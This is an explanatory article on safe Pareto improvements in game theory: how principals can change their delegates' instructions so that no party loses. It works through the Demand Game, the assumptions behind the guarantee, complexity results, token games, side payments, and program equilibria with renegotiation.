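# Safe Pareto improvements: changing delegates' instructions so that no party loses

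## How a change of instructions can be guaranteed to hurt nobody

When several parties give instructions to people or programs acting for them, a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to those instructions that is certain to leave every party at least as well off as it would have been without the change. The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each party's result depends on what the others do. A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that leaves nobody worse off; it is strict if at least one party gains. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* uses "safe" to mean that everyone benefits regardless of the strategies they started with.

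Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, gave the idea its general form, building on an earlier proposal called surrogate goals. In their setting, principals have a stake in a game and representatives play it for them. A representative may be a negotiator working under a contract or a software agent. Most economists who study delegation worry about agents with interests of their own, but Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives pursue whatever goals their instructions give them. The principals delegate because the representatives are better placed to judge the game. If each principal just says "play this game as well as you can", the result is default play. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether other instructions can improve on default play for everyone when the principals do not know what default play would be.

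### The Demand Game

Geologists have found oil in a desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each country can demand the desert with its military (DM), refrain from demanding it but guard its own borders with its military (RM), demand it by sending only its leader (DL), or refrain and have no military (RL). The table gives the payoffs when the two countries are equally armed, with Aliceland's payoff first in each cell.

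| | Both demand | Only Aliceland demands | Only Bobbesia demands | Neither demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Both unarmed** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If only one country has an army, it invades the other, getting 5 and leaving the invaded country with −5, whatever either of them demanded. Each country does better with an army than without, whatever the other does. In game theory terms, DM and RM strictly dominate DL and RL, so a competent player will never choose to go without an army. Yet if both countries demand the desert, they get 1 each when unarmed, while armed countries go to war and get −3 each.

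The two parliaments hand the decision to commissions led by Alice and Bob, whose judgement they trust more than their own. The armed part of the game has several Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices where no player would gain by changing only their own choice. In one, Aliceland demands and Bobbesia yields; in another, the roles are reversed; in a third, both commissions choose at random. Picking one of them is called equilibrium selection, which *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem". Even two brilliant strategists may each aim for the equilibrium that favours their own side, and then the countries go to war.

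Now suppose both parliaments change their instructions so that the commissions may choose only between DL and RL, and must treat a clash of leaders as if it were worth −3 to each side. The parliaments can enforce the second requirement by basing the commissions' pay on the altered payoffs, so that Alice and Bob lose as much from a diplomatic clash as they would have lost from a war. Each parliament's new instructions apply only if the other parliament gives the same ones.

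| Default outcome | Countries' payoffs | Counterpart under the new instruction | Payoffs the commissions play for | Countries' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM, DM | −3, −3 | DL, DL | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| DM, RM | 2, 0 | DL, RL | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| RM, DM | 0, 2 | RL, DL | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| RM, RM | 1, 1 | RL, RL | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Disarming would not be safe without the pretended −3. If the commissions counted a clash of leaders at its true value of 1, demanding would strictly dominate refraining, because it gives 1 rather than 0 if the other side demands and 2 rather than 1 if it refrains. Both commissions would then always demand, and each country would always get 1. A country whose commission would have won the desert under the original instructions, for a payoff of 2, would therefore lose by disarming. The −3 gives a commission that would have yielded the same reason to yield as before.

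The random equilibrium shows the size of the gain. If the other side demands with probability p, demanding is worth −3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 5p and refraining is worth 1 − p. The two are equal at p = 1/4. War then has probability 1/16, and each country expects

−3 × 1/16 + 2 × 3/16 + 0 × 3/16 + 1 × 9/16 = 0.75.

If the commissions play the leaders' game in the same way, the sum changes only in its first term, where 1 replaces −3, so each country expects exactly 1.

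Three of the four rows in the table leave the countries' payoffs unchanged, and the row for war raises each country's payoff by 4. Each country's expected gain is therefore 4 times the probability of war, whatever the commissions do. The gain is 0.25 in the random equilibrium, 4 if war was certain and 0 if war was impossible. It is never negative, so the comparison does not depend on the figure of 1/4. In the conference version of the paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer set the payoff from war at −5 instead, which makes the multiplier 6 but does not change the argument.

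A parliament that trusted the figure of 0.75 could simply offer a fixed settlement at (1, 1) instead. Arguably it should trust the figure, because the random equilibrium is the only one that treats the two countries alike. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that they chose a symmetric game only for simplicity, and that in many games nobody can say which equilibrium to expect.

A fixed settlement is even harder to agree on when the players expect different outcomes without it. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out that players may each expect their own favourite equilibrium, or pretend to as a bargaining tactic. In the Demand Game, suppose that Aliceland and Bobbesia are each sure the other will yield, so each expects a payoff of 2. No outcome of the game gives them a combined payoff above 2, so no settlement can satisfy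 both. Both can still accept the leaders' game, because each believes that its commission will win there too and so expects to lose nothing by switching. If both commissions are as stubborn as their parliaments hope, the default outcome is war, and the new instruction leaves each country 4 better off.

### The definition

Write G for the original game and G′ for an altered one, in which the representatives choose from some or all of the original actions and may have entirely different payoffs to pursue. Let Π(G) stand for the outcome that results when the representatives play G. The principals do not know this outcome, so it is a random variable. Let u give the principals' own payoffs, never the ones written into the instructions. Then, in the definition that Oesterheld and Conitzer use:

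- G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) for every principal, with certainty.
- It is a strict SPI if, in addition, uᵢ(Π(G′)) > uᵢ(Π(G)) with positive probability for at least one principal i.

The online text of the definition has a misprint that puts Π(G′) on both sides of the strict inequality. The right-hand side should be Π(G), the default outcome.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is an easy example. Each player can cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 2, but defecting strictly dominates cooperating, so default play is certain to be mutual defection. An instruction that leaves both representatives no action except cooperation is therefore a strict SPI. Because everyone can predict default play here, a plain agreement would work as well. The definition is more useful in games like the Demand Game, where nobody can predict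 the default play Π(G).

Requiring certainty is a demanding standard, which Oesterheld and Conitzer justify by the kind of ignorance a principal may face. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can put odds on what may happen, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A principal facing a hard game may have several models of how the representatives think and no odds on which model is right. Even then, it is widely accepted that the principal should prefer an option that does at least as well under every model and better under some, as an SPI does.

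### Two assumptions about the representatives

The payoffs alone don't determine what Alice and Bob will do. Being certain that a change of instructions hurts nobody, as the definition requires, therefore takes some assumption about the representatives, except in trivial cases such as a game with one outcome that is best for everybody. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions, which link how the representatives play one game to how they play another without predicting how they will play any hard game.

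The removal assumption is that representatives never play a strictly dominated action, and that deleting such an action does not change how they play the rest. Applying it repeatedly turns any game into its reduced game, which has no strictly dominated actions. The reduced game of the Demand Game is the two-by-two game of DM and RM. Game theorists have rarely questioned removing such actions, and no Nash equilibrium uses an action that repeated removal eliminates. The assumption also implies, for example, that representatives do not favor an action because it dominates many others.

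The removal assumption fails if the representatives are not playing a single simultaneous round. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that, in most games, they must rule out representatives who can make binding commitments of their own, delegate further or play the game repeatedly. This matters in practice because capable negotiators can often do these things. Suppose Alice and Bob could sign an enforceable disarmament treaty that gave each country a payoff of 1. Default play would then include actions that the assumption excludes. The new instruction could also do harm, because in the leaders' game one side might demand while the other yields, and the yielding country would get 0 instead of the 1 it would have got from the treaty.

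One might hope to delete more actions, and so find more SPIs, by using weak dominance. An action is weakly dominated if some other action never does worse and sometimes does better. The trouble is that the result can depend on the order of deletion. Take a game in which one player picks Top, Middle or Bottom and the other picks Left or Right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
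| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Middle weakly dominates both Top and Bottom. If Top is deleted first, Right weakly dominates Left, so Left is deleted next, whereas deleting Bottom first makes Left weakly dominate Right, so Right is deleted. If we assumed that representatives never play actions deleted in this way, the second player could play neither Left nor Right, which is impossible. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the contradiction in general form. Strict dominance avoids it because every order of deletion ends in the same reduced game. This is also true of some stronger notions, such as strict dominance by a random mixture of actions, and the framework could use those instead.

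The isomorphism assumption concerns games that are the same apart from names and units. Two games are isomorphic if one can pair each player's actions in one game with that player's actions in the other so that payoffs in matching outcomes satisfy uᵢ = λᵢuᵢ′ + cᵢ, where λᵢ and cᵢ are constants for each player and λᵢ is positive. Rescaling or shifting a player's payoffs does not change that player's preferences, even among gambles. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives play isomorphic games isomorphically, provided that neither game contains a strictly dominated action. For example, if Bob would yield to Alice in the armed game, he would also yield to her in the leaders' game.

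Names do affect how people play, though. The economist Thomas Schelling described focal points, which are options that players converge on because they stand out. Two people who must pick the same box will both take the only red one, even though the payoffs do not favour red. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that where context affects play, it belongs in the description of the game. The isomorphism assumption then either does not apply, or applies only once the context has been translated along with the actions. They do not formalise context, and assume for the rest of the paper that it is irrelevant.

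The reply keeps the assumption coherent, but the assumption then applies to fewer cases. A commission may be more willing to press a claim by sending a head of state than by sending an army, even when its own pay is identical. The leaders would then clash in some situations where one army would have stayed behind its borders, and the country that would have won the desert by default would get 1 instead of 2. So the guarantee in the Demand Game holds only to the extent that the altered pay scheme makes the two decisions feel alike to Alice and Bob.

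The assumption is harder to state for games that are isomorphic to themselves in several ways. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, renaming Rock as Paper, Paper as Scissors and Scissors as Rock leaves the game unchanged. If play had to respect every such renaming, a representative who plays Rock would have to play Paper in the same game. The assumption therefore requires only that some isomorphism links play in the two games. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) similarly requires that some isomorphism map the actual outcome of one game to the actual outcome of the other. The principals need not know which isomorphism it is, because Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if one isomorphism between two games is Pareto-improving, all of them are.

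Oesterheld and Conitzer sketch a construction to show that representatives can satisfy both assumptions at once. Each representative gets a book with one reduced game per page, chosen so that every reduced game is isomorphic to the game on exactly one page. Each page also lists one action for the representative to take. Faced with a new game, the representative deletes the strictly dominated actions, finds the page that matches what is left, translates the listed action into the new game's labels and plays it. Deleting a dominated action beforehand makes no difference, because the reduced game is the same. Isomorphic games lead to the same page, so the representatives play them in matching ways.

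The books can prescribe anything. Alice's and Bob's may both prescribe "demand" on the page for the Demand Game, in which case the default is certain war and the new instruction turns it into a harmless clash. The construction therefore proves that the assumptions are consistent, but it is no evidence that real negotiators satisfy them. "With certainty" means that the improvement holds for every individual result, not just on average. Where sensible play is random, the randomising is done when the book is printed, so one coin toss settles every game on a page. If representatives tossed a new coin for each game, Aliceland might get 2 in the armed game and 0 in the leaders' game by luck alone. With the same odds in both games, the expected payoffs would still improve, but the individual results would no longer be sure to correspond.

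### From correspondence to guarantee

To reason from these assumptions, Oesterheld and Conitzer use a notation for how play in two games is related. An outcome correspondence Φ assigns to each outcome of G a set of outcomes of G′. They write G ~Φ G′ if Π(G′) is certain to lie in Φ(Π(G)), meaning that the outcome of G′ is always one of those Φ assigns to the outcome of G. If this relation holds and Φ assigns the empty set to an outcome of G, that outcome never occurs. Correspondences can be reversed, and one from G to H can be combined with one from H to K to give one from G to K.

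The sets allow for partial knowledge. In *Choosing What Game to Play*, Oesterheld and Conitzer compare two games in which both players do best if both take a risky action. The only difference is that the second game's payoffs make the risky action more attractive to each player. A player who takes the risk in the first game would then plausibly take it in the second, but a player who chooses the cautious action in the first might choose either action in the second.

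An outcome correspondence from G to G′ is Pareto-improving if every outcome it allows in G′ is at least as good for all principals as the corresponding outcome of G. The central theorem is that G′ is an SPI on G exactly when a Pareto-improving correspondence exists.

If such a Φ exists, then G′ is an SPI, because its outcome is certain to be one that Φ allows, and all of those are at least as good for everyone. Conversely, if G′ is an SPI, let Φ assign to each outcome of G all the outcomes of G′ that are at least as good for every principal. By the definition of an SPI, the outcome of G′ always falls in that set. This second half nearly restates the definition, but the first half is useful in practice because it lets the principals establish an SPI by chaining together small, plausible links.

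For the Demand Game the chain has two links.

1. Apply the removal assumption four times to delete DL and RL for both countries. The resulting correspondence takes each of the four armed outcomes to itself and assigns the empty set to the other twelve.
2. Match DM with DL and RM with RL. The payoffs that the commissions pursue in the leaders' game are identical to those of the armed game, so the two are isomorphic with λ = 1 and c = 0 for both players. By the isomorphism assumption, play in one corresponds to play in the other.
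3. Chain the two correspondences. The result leads from the full Demand Game to the leaders' game.
4. Compare the countries' own payoffs in each matching pair. War at (−3, −3) goes with a clash of leaders at (1, 1), and the other three pairs have equal payoffs. The correspondence is Pareto-improving.

By the theorem, the leaders' game is an SPI on the Demand Game. It is strict if war has any positive probability by default.

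Later papers vary the definition. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* calls an SPI strict if at least one way of playing consistent with the assumptions brings a strict gain, so the principals need not assign war a positive probability. *Choosing What Game to Play* calls an SPI strict only if every possible result is a strict improvement, a test the leaders' game fails because three of its four outcomes change nothing. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, no longer define SPIs in terms of altered payoffs. They count any transformation of the players' strategies that never leaves a player worse off and sometimes leaves one better off.

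In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld build the two assumptions into the definition. One game is an SPI on another if their reduced games are isomorphic and each outcome of the first is at least as good for every player as its counterpart in the second, and strictly better for some player in at least one outcome. This definition is quicker to check, but it uses a single set of payoffs for the players throughout. It therefore doesn't cover an instruction to count a harmless clash as −3, and they treat such instructions as a separate family.

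## Which games allow a safe improvement, and how to find it

In the Demand Game the improvement is easy to spot, because the leaders' game has the same shape as the armed game. In other games somebody has to search for one. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that under their two assumptions the search comes down to two steps:

1. Delete strictly dominated actions until only the reduced game is left.
2. Match each action in the reduced game with an action of the same player in the full game, using no action twice, so that every outcome goes to one at least as good for every principal.

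If a matching passes, the new instruction tells delegates to choose only among the matched actions and to pursue the payoffs of the outcomes those actions stand for. In the Demand Game, each country has two actions left and four to match them with. That makes 12 matchings per country and 144 in all, of which two pass. One matches every action with itself and so changes nothing, and the other produces the leaders' game.

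If step 1 deletes nothing, step 2 can only shuffle the outcomes of the same game. This leaves the sum of each player's payoffs over all outcomes unchanged, so no outcome can improve for a player unless another gets worse for that player. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers race towards each other and each may dare or swerve. Neither action dominates the other, so altered instructions of this kind cannot help.

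Step 1 is quick, but the number of matchings grows very rapidly with the size of the reduced game. A player with 20 actions, of which 10 survive, has about 670 billion. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether an SPI exists is NP-complete, even with two players. A proposed solution is therefore quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also quickly solve many other problems for which no fast method is known.

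The proof starts from a known hard problem, subgraph isomorphism, which asks whether a small network of points and arrows occurs somewhere inside a larger one. It represents each network as a table, with a 1 where an arrow runs from the row's point to the column's point and a 0 elsewhere. In outline, the small table supplies the payoffs of the reduced game, and the large table supplies payoffs elsewhere in the full game. A matching that lowers no payoff must send every 1 to a 1, and therefore every arrow to an arrow. A fast method for finding SPIs would therefore also be a fast way to find the small network inside the larger one.

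The search remains manageable for small games. If the full game has m actions in total and the reduced game has l, the search takes on the order of mˡ steps. For example, if two countries have 50 options each in the full game and two each in the reduced game, then m = 100 and l = 4. The search then takes about 100 million steps, which a computer can do quickly.

### Token games

Matching replaces whole actions, so when Aliceland exchanges DM for DL, every outcome that involves DM changes, although only war needed replacing. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore also consider token games, in which the representatives choose between meaningless symbols and the principals commit beforehand to translating the result into real actions.

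Suppose that neither country can send an unarmed leader, so that only DM and RM are available. The representatives choose between two symbols, "demand" and "refrain", for the same payoffs as in the armed game, including −3 each if both demand. The principals translate the result literally unless both representatives pick "demand". In that case, both countries refrain and get 1 each instead of going to war.

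For each outcome that default play might produce, the principals check whether some lottery over the game's outcomes would be at least as good for everyone and better for someone. They can do each check in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size, by using linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. If they find such a lottery for any outcome, they replace that outcome with the lottery and leave the others unchanged. If they find none, no strict SPI exists.

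The drawback is a more demanding procedure. The representatives have to finish the symbolic game before anyone acts, and the translation must not change what the real outcomes are worth. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that it might do so in Chicken, where drivers win their friends' admiration by accepting a grave risk and may not impress anybody by winning a symbolic game.

Some improvements cannot be made safely even with token games. Oesterheld and Conitzer give a game in which each player chooses a, b or c, and c is strictly dominated. Suppose default play results in (4, 0) half the time and (0, 4) the other half, so each player expects 2. If both played c, each would get 3 for certain, but no SPI can achieve this. The pair (3, 3) has the highest total in the game, so the players can average (3, 3) only by getting it every time. But a player who would have received 4 must still receive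 at least 4, and every feasible outcome that gives one player 4 gives the other 0. An SPI must therefore leave both default outcomes unchanged.

An SPI must not depend on how likely each outcome of default play is, so the players lose this gain. But in the armed half of the Demand Game, they lose nothing from this restriction, because token games can achieve every improvement in expected payoffs, safe or not.

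### Promises that others can check

For altered payoffs to work, Bobbesia has to believe that Alice really treats a clash of leaders as a loss of 3. A delegate's published pay contract might convince it, but nobody can inspect the motives of a head of government who decides in person. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* therefore considers only promises that others can later check were kept, so that courts or reputation can enforce them. With such promises, the parties can play the game themselves, for their true payoffs.

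The simplest such promise is disarmament, a commitment not to take certain actions. In the paper's example, Alice, a contract lawyer, negotiates with Bob. Each makes a low, medium or high demand. Alice can also hide loopholes in the fine print, and Bob can insist on a simple contract, which limits the damage from loopholes but is less flexible. Alice always does better with loopholes, so Bob expects them and insists on simplicity. If Alice publicly renounces loopholes, Bob can accept a flexible contract. The bargaining over demands keeps its structure, and each player's payoff is exactly 1 higher in every outcome.

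The printed payoffs do not quite support this. Once Alice has renounced loopholes, Bob gets the same from a simple contract as from a flexible one, so strict dominance gives him no reason to switch. If he still insisted on a simple contract, Alice would get 1 less than by default. The example works if a simple contract is also slightly worse for Bob than a flexible one.

Disarmament is easy to understand, but finding a disarmament that gives an SPI is hard. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* proves that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. Even checking whether a proposed disarmament gives an SPI is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of telling whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. Most computer scientists believe this problem is harder than problems with efficient algorithms but easier than NP-complete ones.

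Token games also work with observable promises, but the players now pursue their true payoffs, so changing the translation can change their incentives. To preserve those incentives, the new translation must stretch and shift each player's payoffs by the same amounts in every outcome, which means the players can no longer repair only one outcome.

In the paper's example, two countries dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can claim either the full seaway or only the disputed part, by navy or by announcement. Claiming the full seaway is strictly dominated. The token game turns each remaining payoff v into 0.6v + 2.

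| Default outcome | Default payoffs | Token payoffs | What the countries do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | A lottery over three outcomes, worth (2, 2), (8, −1) and (−1, 8) |
| One navy, one announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | (8, −1) with probability 2/3, (−1, 8) with probability 1/3 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | (2, 2) or (−10, −10), with equal probability |

The outcomes worth 8 and −1 arise when both countries claim the full seaway and only one sends its navy. Their total of 7 is higher than the total of any outcome in default play, and the lotteries divide it between the countries. Under the last row, the countries must really fight half the time after a symbolic clash. If they always made peace instead, sending the navy in the token game would carry no risk, and both would do it.

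Each player's new payoff is a straight-line function of the old one. A payoff pair that no lottery can improve must stay unchanged, and a straight-line function that leaves two values unchanged leaves all values unchanged. So in a two-player game, if the reduced game contains two different payoff pairs that are Pareto-optimal in the full game, no SPI of this kind exists. If it contains none, such an SPI always exists. If it contains exactly one, existence depends on where that pair lies among each player's payoffs. For any number of players, linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether such an SPI exists.

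Players can again replace single outcomes if they can credibly reveal what they would have done by default. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* gives the example of a player who is known to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. If every player's default is visible in this way, the players can jointly commit to something better whenever those defaults would have led to a poor outcome.

### Payments, burning and outside buyers

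Sauerberg and Oesterheld add money to these token games. Their example, Chicken with Concede, is Chicken with an extra action for Player 2.

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 never concedes by default, because swerving is always better. Yet conceding produces a total of 8, while no other outcome produces more than 6. If the players can pay each other, they can share the 8 in whatever way the tokens dictate. They design a token game that turns each default payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5:

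- When one token says "dare" and the other "swerve", the payoffs 5 and 1 become 5 and 3. Player 2 concedes, and Player 1 pays over 3 or 5, depending on who won.
- When both say "swerve", 3 each becomes 4 each. Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 4.
- When both say "dare", −9 each becomes −2 each. The players crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

A player who was sure of winning still gets 5, and everybody else does better.

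With payments, only the total payoff matters. An SPI always exists if no outcome of the reduced game reaches the highest total in the full game, because the players can then add a little to everyone's payoff in every outcome. Payments can help even when no action is dominated. In a version of Chicken where Player 1 gets 6 for winning and Player 2 gets only 5, the highest total is 7, and the players reach it only when Player 1 wins. A token game can then move all of Player 1's payoffs a fifth of the way towards 6, for example raising the payoff for yielding from 1 to 2. This is an SPI, but Player 2's payoffs cannot change, so Player 2 has no positive reason to agree to it.

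More surprisingly, destroying value can make an SPI possible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct a game in which any SPI must raise Player 1's payoffs and leave Player 2's unchanged. One default outcome has payoffs (4, 0), and every outcome that gives Player 1 more than 4 also gives Player 2 more than 0, which would change Player 2's incentives. The players can instead commit to an outcome worth 5 to each and have Player 2 burn their own 5, which leaves (5, 0). In two-player games where an SPI is possible only with burning, it never benefits more than one player.

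In ordinary Chicken, where either winner gets 5, payments alone achieve nothing. Three of the four outcomes already have the highest total, 6, and the crash totals −18. But the players can bring in an outsider by selling a security before the game and splitting the proceeds. They commit to swerve whatever the tokens show, which is worth 3 to each, and then to make payments until each has the payoff that the tokens indicate. If the tokens show a crash, each player must fall from 3 to −9, so each pays 12, and the holder of the security receives the 24. Whatever happens, each player gets the usual payoff plus half the sale price.

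Suppose the buyer expects the random equilibrium, in which each player dares with probability 1/6. The security pays 24 with probability 1/36, so it is worth 24/36 = 2/3. Without the scheme, the players' expected total is 16/3. If the buyer pays the full 2/3, the total rises to 6, the highest possible in the game.

The buyer, unlike the players, needs to know the odds of a crash to tell whether the deal is a gain. For the buyer, the deal is an ordinary gamble that loses the purchase price 35 times out of 36 and pays 24 otherwise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld do not consider this a problem, since an outsider has no stake in the game and no bargaining reason to misstate the odds. They do require that the buyer cannot influence play, because a buyer who collects 24 after a crash has an incentive to cause one. The players must also make no other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the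 price by making a crash more likely. The price must stay hidden until after play, so that the players learn nothing about each other from it.

If these conditions hold and the buyer thinks every outcome of the reduced game is possible, the scheme works in almost any game whose total payoff varies. Two groups with separate games could swap securities instead of selling them, so that nobody would need to estimate odds.

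### How often random games allow an improvement

To compare the forms of commitment, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games, 50,000 of each size from 3×3 to 9×9, drawing every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. As a baseline, they counted the games in which the players could agree on one outcome or lottery that was at least as good for both as every outcome of the reduced game.

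| Form of commitment | Games with an SPI | Games where only one player can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed agreement (baseline) | 7.5% | 0% |
| Altered payoffs (original framework) | 6.4% | 0% |
| Token games with true payoffs | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Token games with burning | 10.6% | 2.6% |
| Token games with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% |

The original framework does slightly worse than the baseline. Payments make by far the largest difference, but in 71% of the games where they create an SPI, only one player can gain. Both players can gain in about 13% of all games using token games with payments, and in 12.1% using the original framework with payments. If the players also rule out actions strictly dominated by a random mixture of other actions, the share of games where token games with payments create an SPI rises from 46.3% to 51.6%.

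These percentages are weak evidence of how often real conflicts allow an SPI. Random payoffs lack the structure that allows one in the Demand Game, where fighting and talking are two ways of pressing the same claim. Three of the four outcomes in that game have exactly the same payoffs with and without armies, and independent random draws almost never produce such ties. The test may therefore understate how often the original framework can find an SPI in practice. It probably overstates how much payments help, because it assumes that players can transfer any amount of value to each other without loss.

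### Choosing a game for others to play

So far the parties have changed their own game. In *Choosing What Game to Play*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a principal who picks a game for other people, as an auction designer does. The principal may care about the players' welfare, one player's success or the principal's own profit. Oesterheld and Conitzer call one game a "safe improvement" on another, without "Pareto", when it is certain to turn out at least as well by the principal's standard.

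The principal may have many outcome correspondences, linking many games. Some conclusions follow by chaining them, as in the Demand Game. Others come from combining correspondences between the same two games. If one correspondence maps outcome a to x or y, and another maps it to y or z, then a leads to y.

These rules are quick to apply, but in general they miss some safe improvements. A safe improvement has to hold under every way of playing that fits all the correspondences at once, and Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether it does is co-NP-complete. This means that a counterexample to a supposed improvement is quick to check, but nobody knows a fast general way to show that none exists.

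The simple rules find every safe improvement in polynomial time when the correspondences are "max-closed". This means that one can rank the outcomes within each game so that, whenever a correspondence allows two pairs of outcomes, it also allows the pair made up of the higher-ranked outcome from each game. The ranking need not reflect anyone's preferences. The removal and isomorphism assumptions both satisfy this condition, as does the assumption that players choose a Nash equilibrium without randomising whenever one exists.

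This is consistent with the earlier proof that finding an SPI is NP-complete. The fast method works through a given list of games and correspondences, but principals who can rewrite their representatives' instructions can create far too many games to list.

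## Whether self-interested parties would adopt one

An SPI leaves every party at least as well off as default play, but a party may do even better by keeping its own instructions while the others change theirs. Suppose Aliceland tells its commission to leave the army at home whatever Bobbesia does. Bobbesia can then invade and get 5, while Aliceland gets −5. Bobbesia can also cheat after disarming. If it tells Bob that a clash of leaders is really worth 1, Bob will always demand the desert. Alice, who must still treat a clash as −3, will yield, and Bobbesia will get 2.

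### Instructions that depend on each other

Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore make each party's instruction conditional on the other's. They build on earlier work on program games, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other programs before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of such a game, so no player can gain by submitting a different program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players can submit "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect." Two copies of this program cooperate, and a player who submits anything else faces defection.

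An SPI also needs a command that tells a representative which game to play but lets it choose the action. Each parliament can then submit the program "If the other program is identical to this one, play the leaders' game; otherwise send the army and demand the desert." The programs compare texts because they could get stuck in an endless loop if each had to run the other to predict its behavior. Parties who hire people could instead sign a joint contract that takes effect only once everybody has signed.

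Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every SPI can be played in a program equilibrium, provided that default play gives each player at least their minimax payoff on average. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold them to when they respond as well as possible. The programs in the proof punish anyone who submits a different program by holding them to their minimax payoff. The SPI gives each player at least as much as default play, which gives at least as much as the punishment, so nobody gains by submitting a different program.

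In the Demand Game the minimax payoff is 0, because a country facing an invading army does best to guard its borders and give up the desert. If default play is certain to lead to war, each country expects −3 and the theorem's condition fails. The two programs are still in equilibrium, because no outcome of the leaders' game gives either country less than 0. The argument works as long as the SPI is at least as good as the punishment, even if default play is not.

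The theorem shows that neither parliament would want to withdraw such a program once both have submitted it, but not that they would submit it in the first place. Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could reach by each choosing an action, possibly at random, as long as each gets at least their minimax payoff. The Demand Game has one equilibrium in which Aliceland always gets the desert and another in which Bobbesia always does. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that to settle on one of these agreements, the players may first have to agree on what would happen without it. The parliaments must also submit exactly the same program, because both armies march if the versions differ by even a comma.

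A party may also have an option that it prefers to both default play and the SPI. If Aliceland is confident that Bobbesia would yield to a published and irrevocable order to invade, it will want to publish that order. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as a separate gap in the case for SPIs, since an SPI is guaranteed only to leave no party worse off than under default play.

### Renegotiation

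A party therefore chooses what to submit based on what it expects from the others. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study players who assign probabilities to the programs the others might choose, then pick the program with the highest expected payoff. If the players' beliefs are wrong, even programs that can read each other may fail to coordinate.

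In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting, each running a program chosen by its principal. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, and slot 2 is the reverse. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each principal may believe that the other's program will probably insist on its own favourite slot, but give way to a program that never budges. The best choice is then a program that never budges. If both principals reason like this, one program picks slot 1, the other picks slot 2, and both principals get 0. The programs can read each other, but by then the principals can no longer rewrite them.

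DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé propose wrapping each player's preferred program, the default program, in a renegotiation program that works as follows:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it does not, run the default program against it.
2. If it does, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Compare the improvements that the two programs propose on that outcome. If they propose the same one, carry it out.
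4. If they propose different ones, do what the default programs would have done.

For the meeting, both programs could propose slot 3 whenever the default programs pick different slots.

A player might worry that being willing to renegotiate weakens their bargaining position. To rule this out, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé assume that players are certain nobody will punish renegotiation. This means that when two programs fail to renegotiate, each treats the other exactly as it would have treated the other's default program. The renegotiation clause then changes the result only if both programs propose the same improvement, and in that case nobody loses. Since the clause does no harm against any program the player considers possible, adding it cannot lower the player's expected payoff, whatever probabilities the player assigns to those programs. But it might not raise the payoff either, so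 DiGiovanni et al. also assume that players renegotiate when they are indifferent.

The argument fails without the assumption about punishment. Suppose Bobbesia submits a program that yields to a demand with no renegotiation clause, but demands the desert itself if there is one. Adding the clause would then change Aliceland's payoff from 2 to −3. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé find such programs implausible, because Aliceland's program would treat Bobbesia's the same with or without the clause. That is reasonable if Bobbesia considers only how it will be treated, but less so if it takes the clause as a sign that Aliceland is afraid of war.

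### The SPI selection problem

Renegotiation also requires both programs to propose the same improvement, and the players may want different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. In their example, each country has another unarmed way to demand the desert, and if both use it, Aliceland annexes the desert peacefully. An SPI can then replace war, worth −3 to each country, with either peaceful annexation, worth 2 to Aliceland and 0 to Bobbesia, or a harmless clash, worth 1 to each. Both countries prefer either outcome to war, but Aliceland prefers annexation and Bobbesia prefers the clash.

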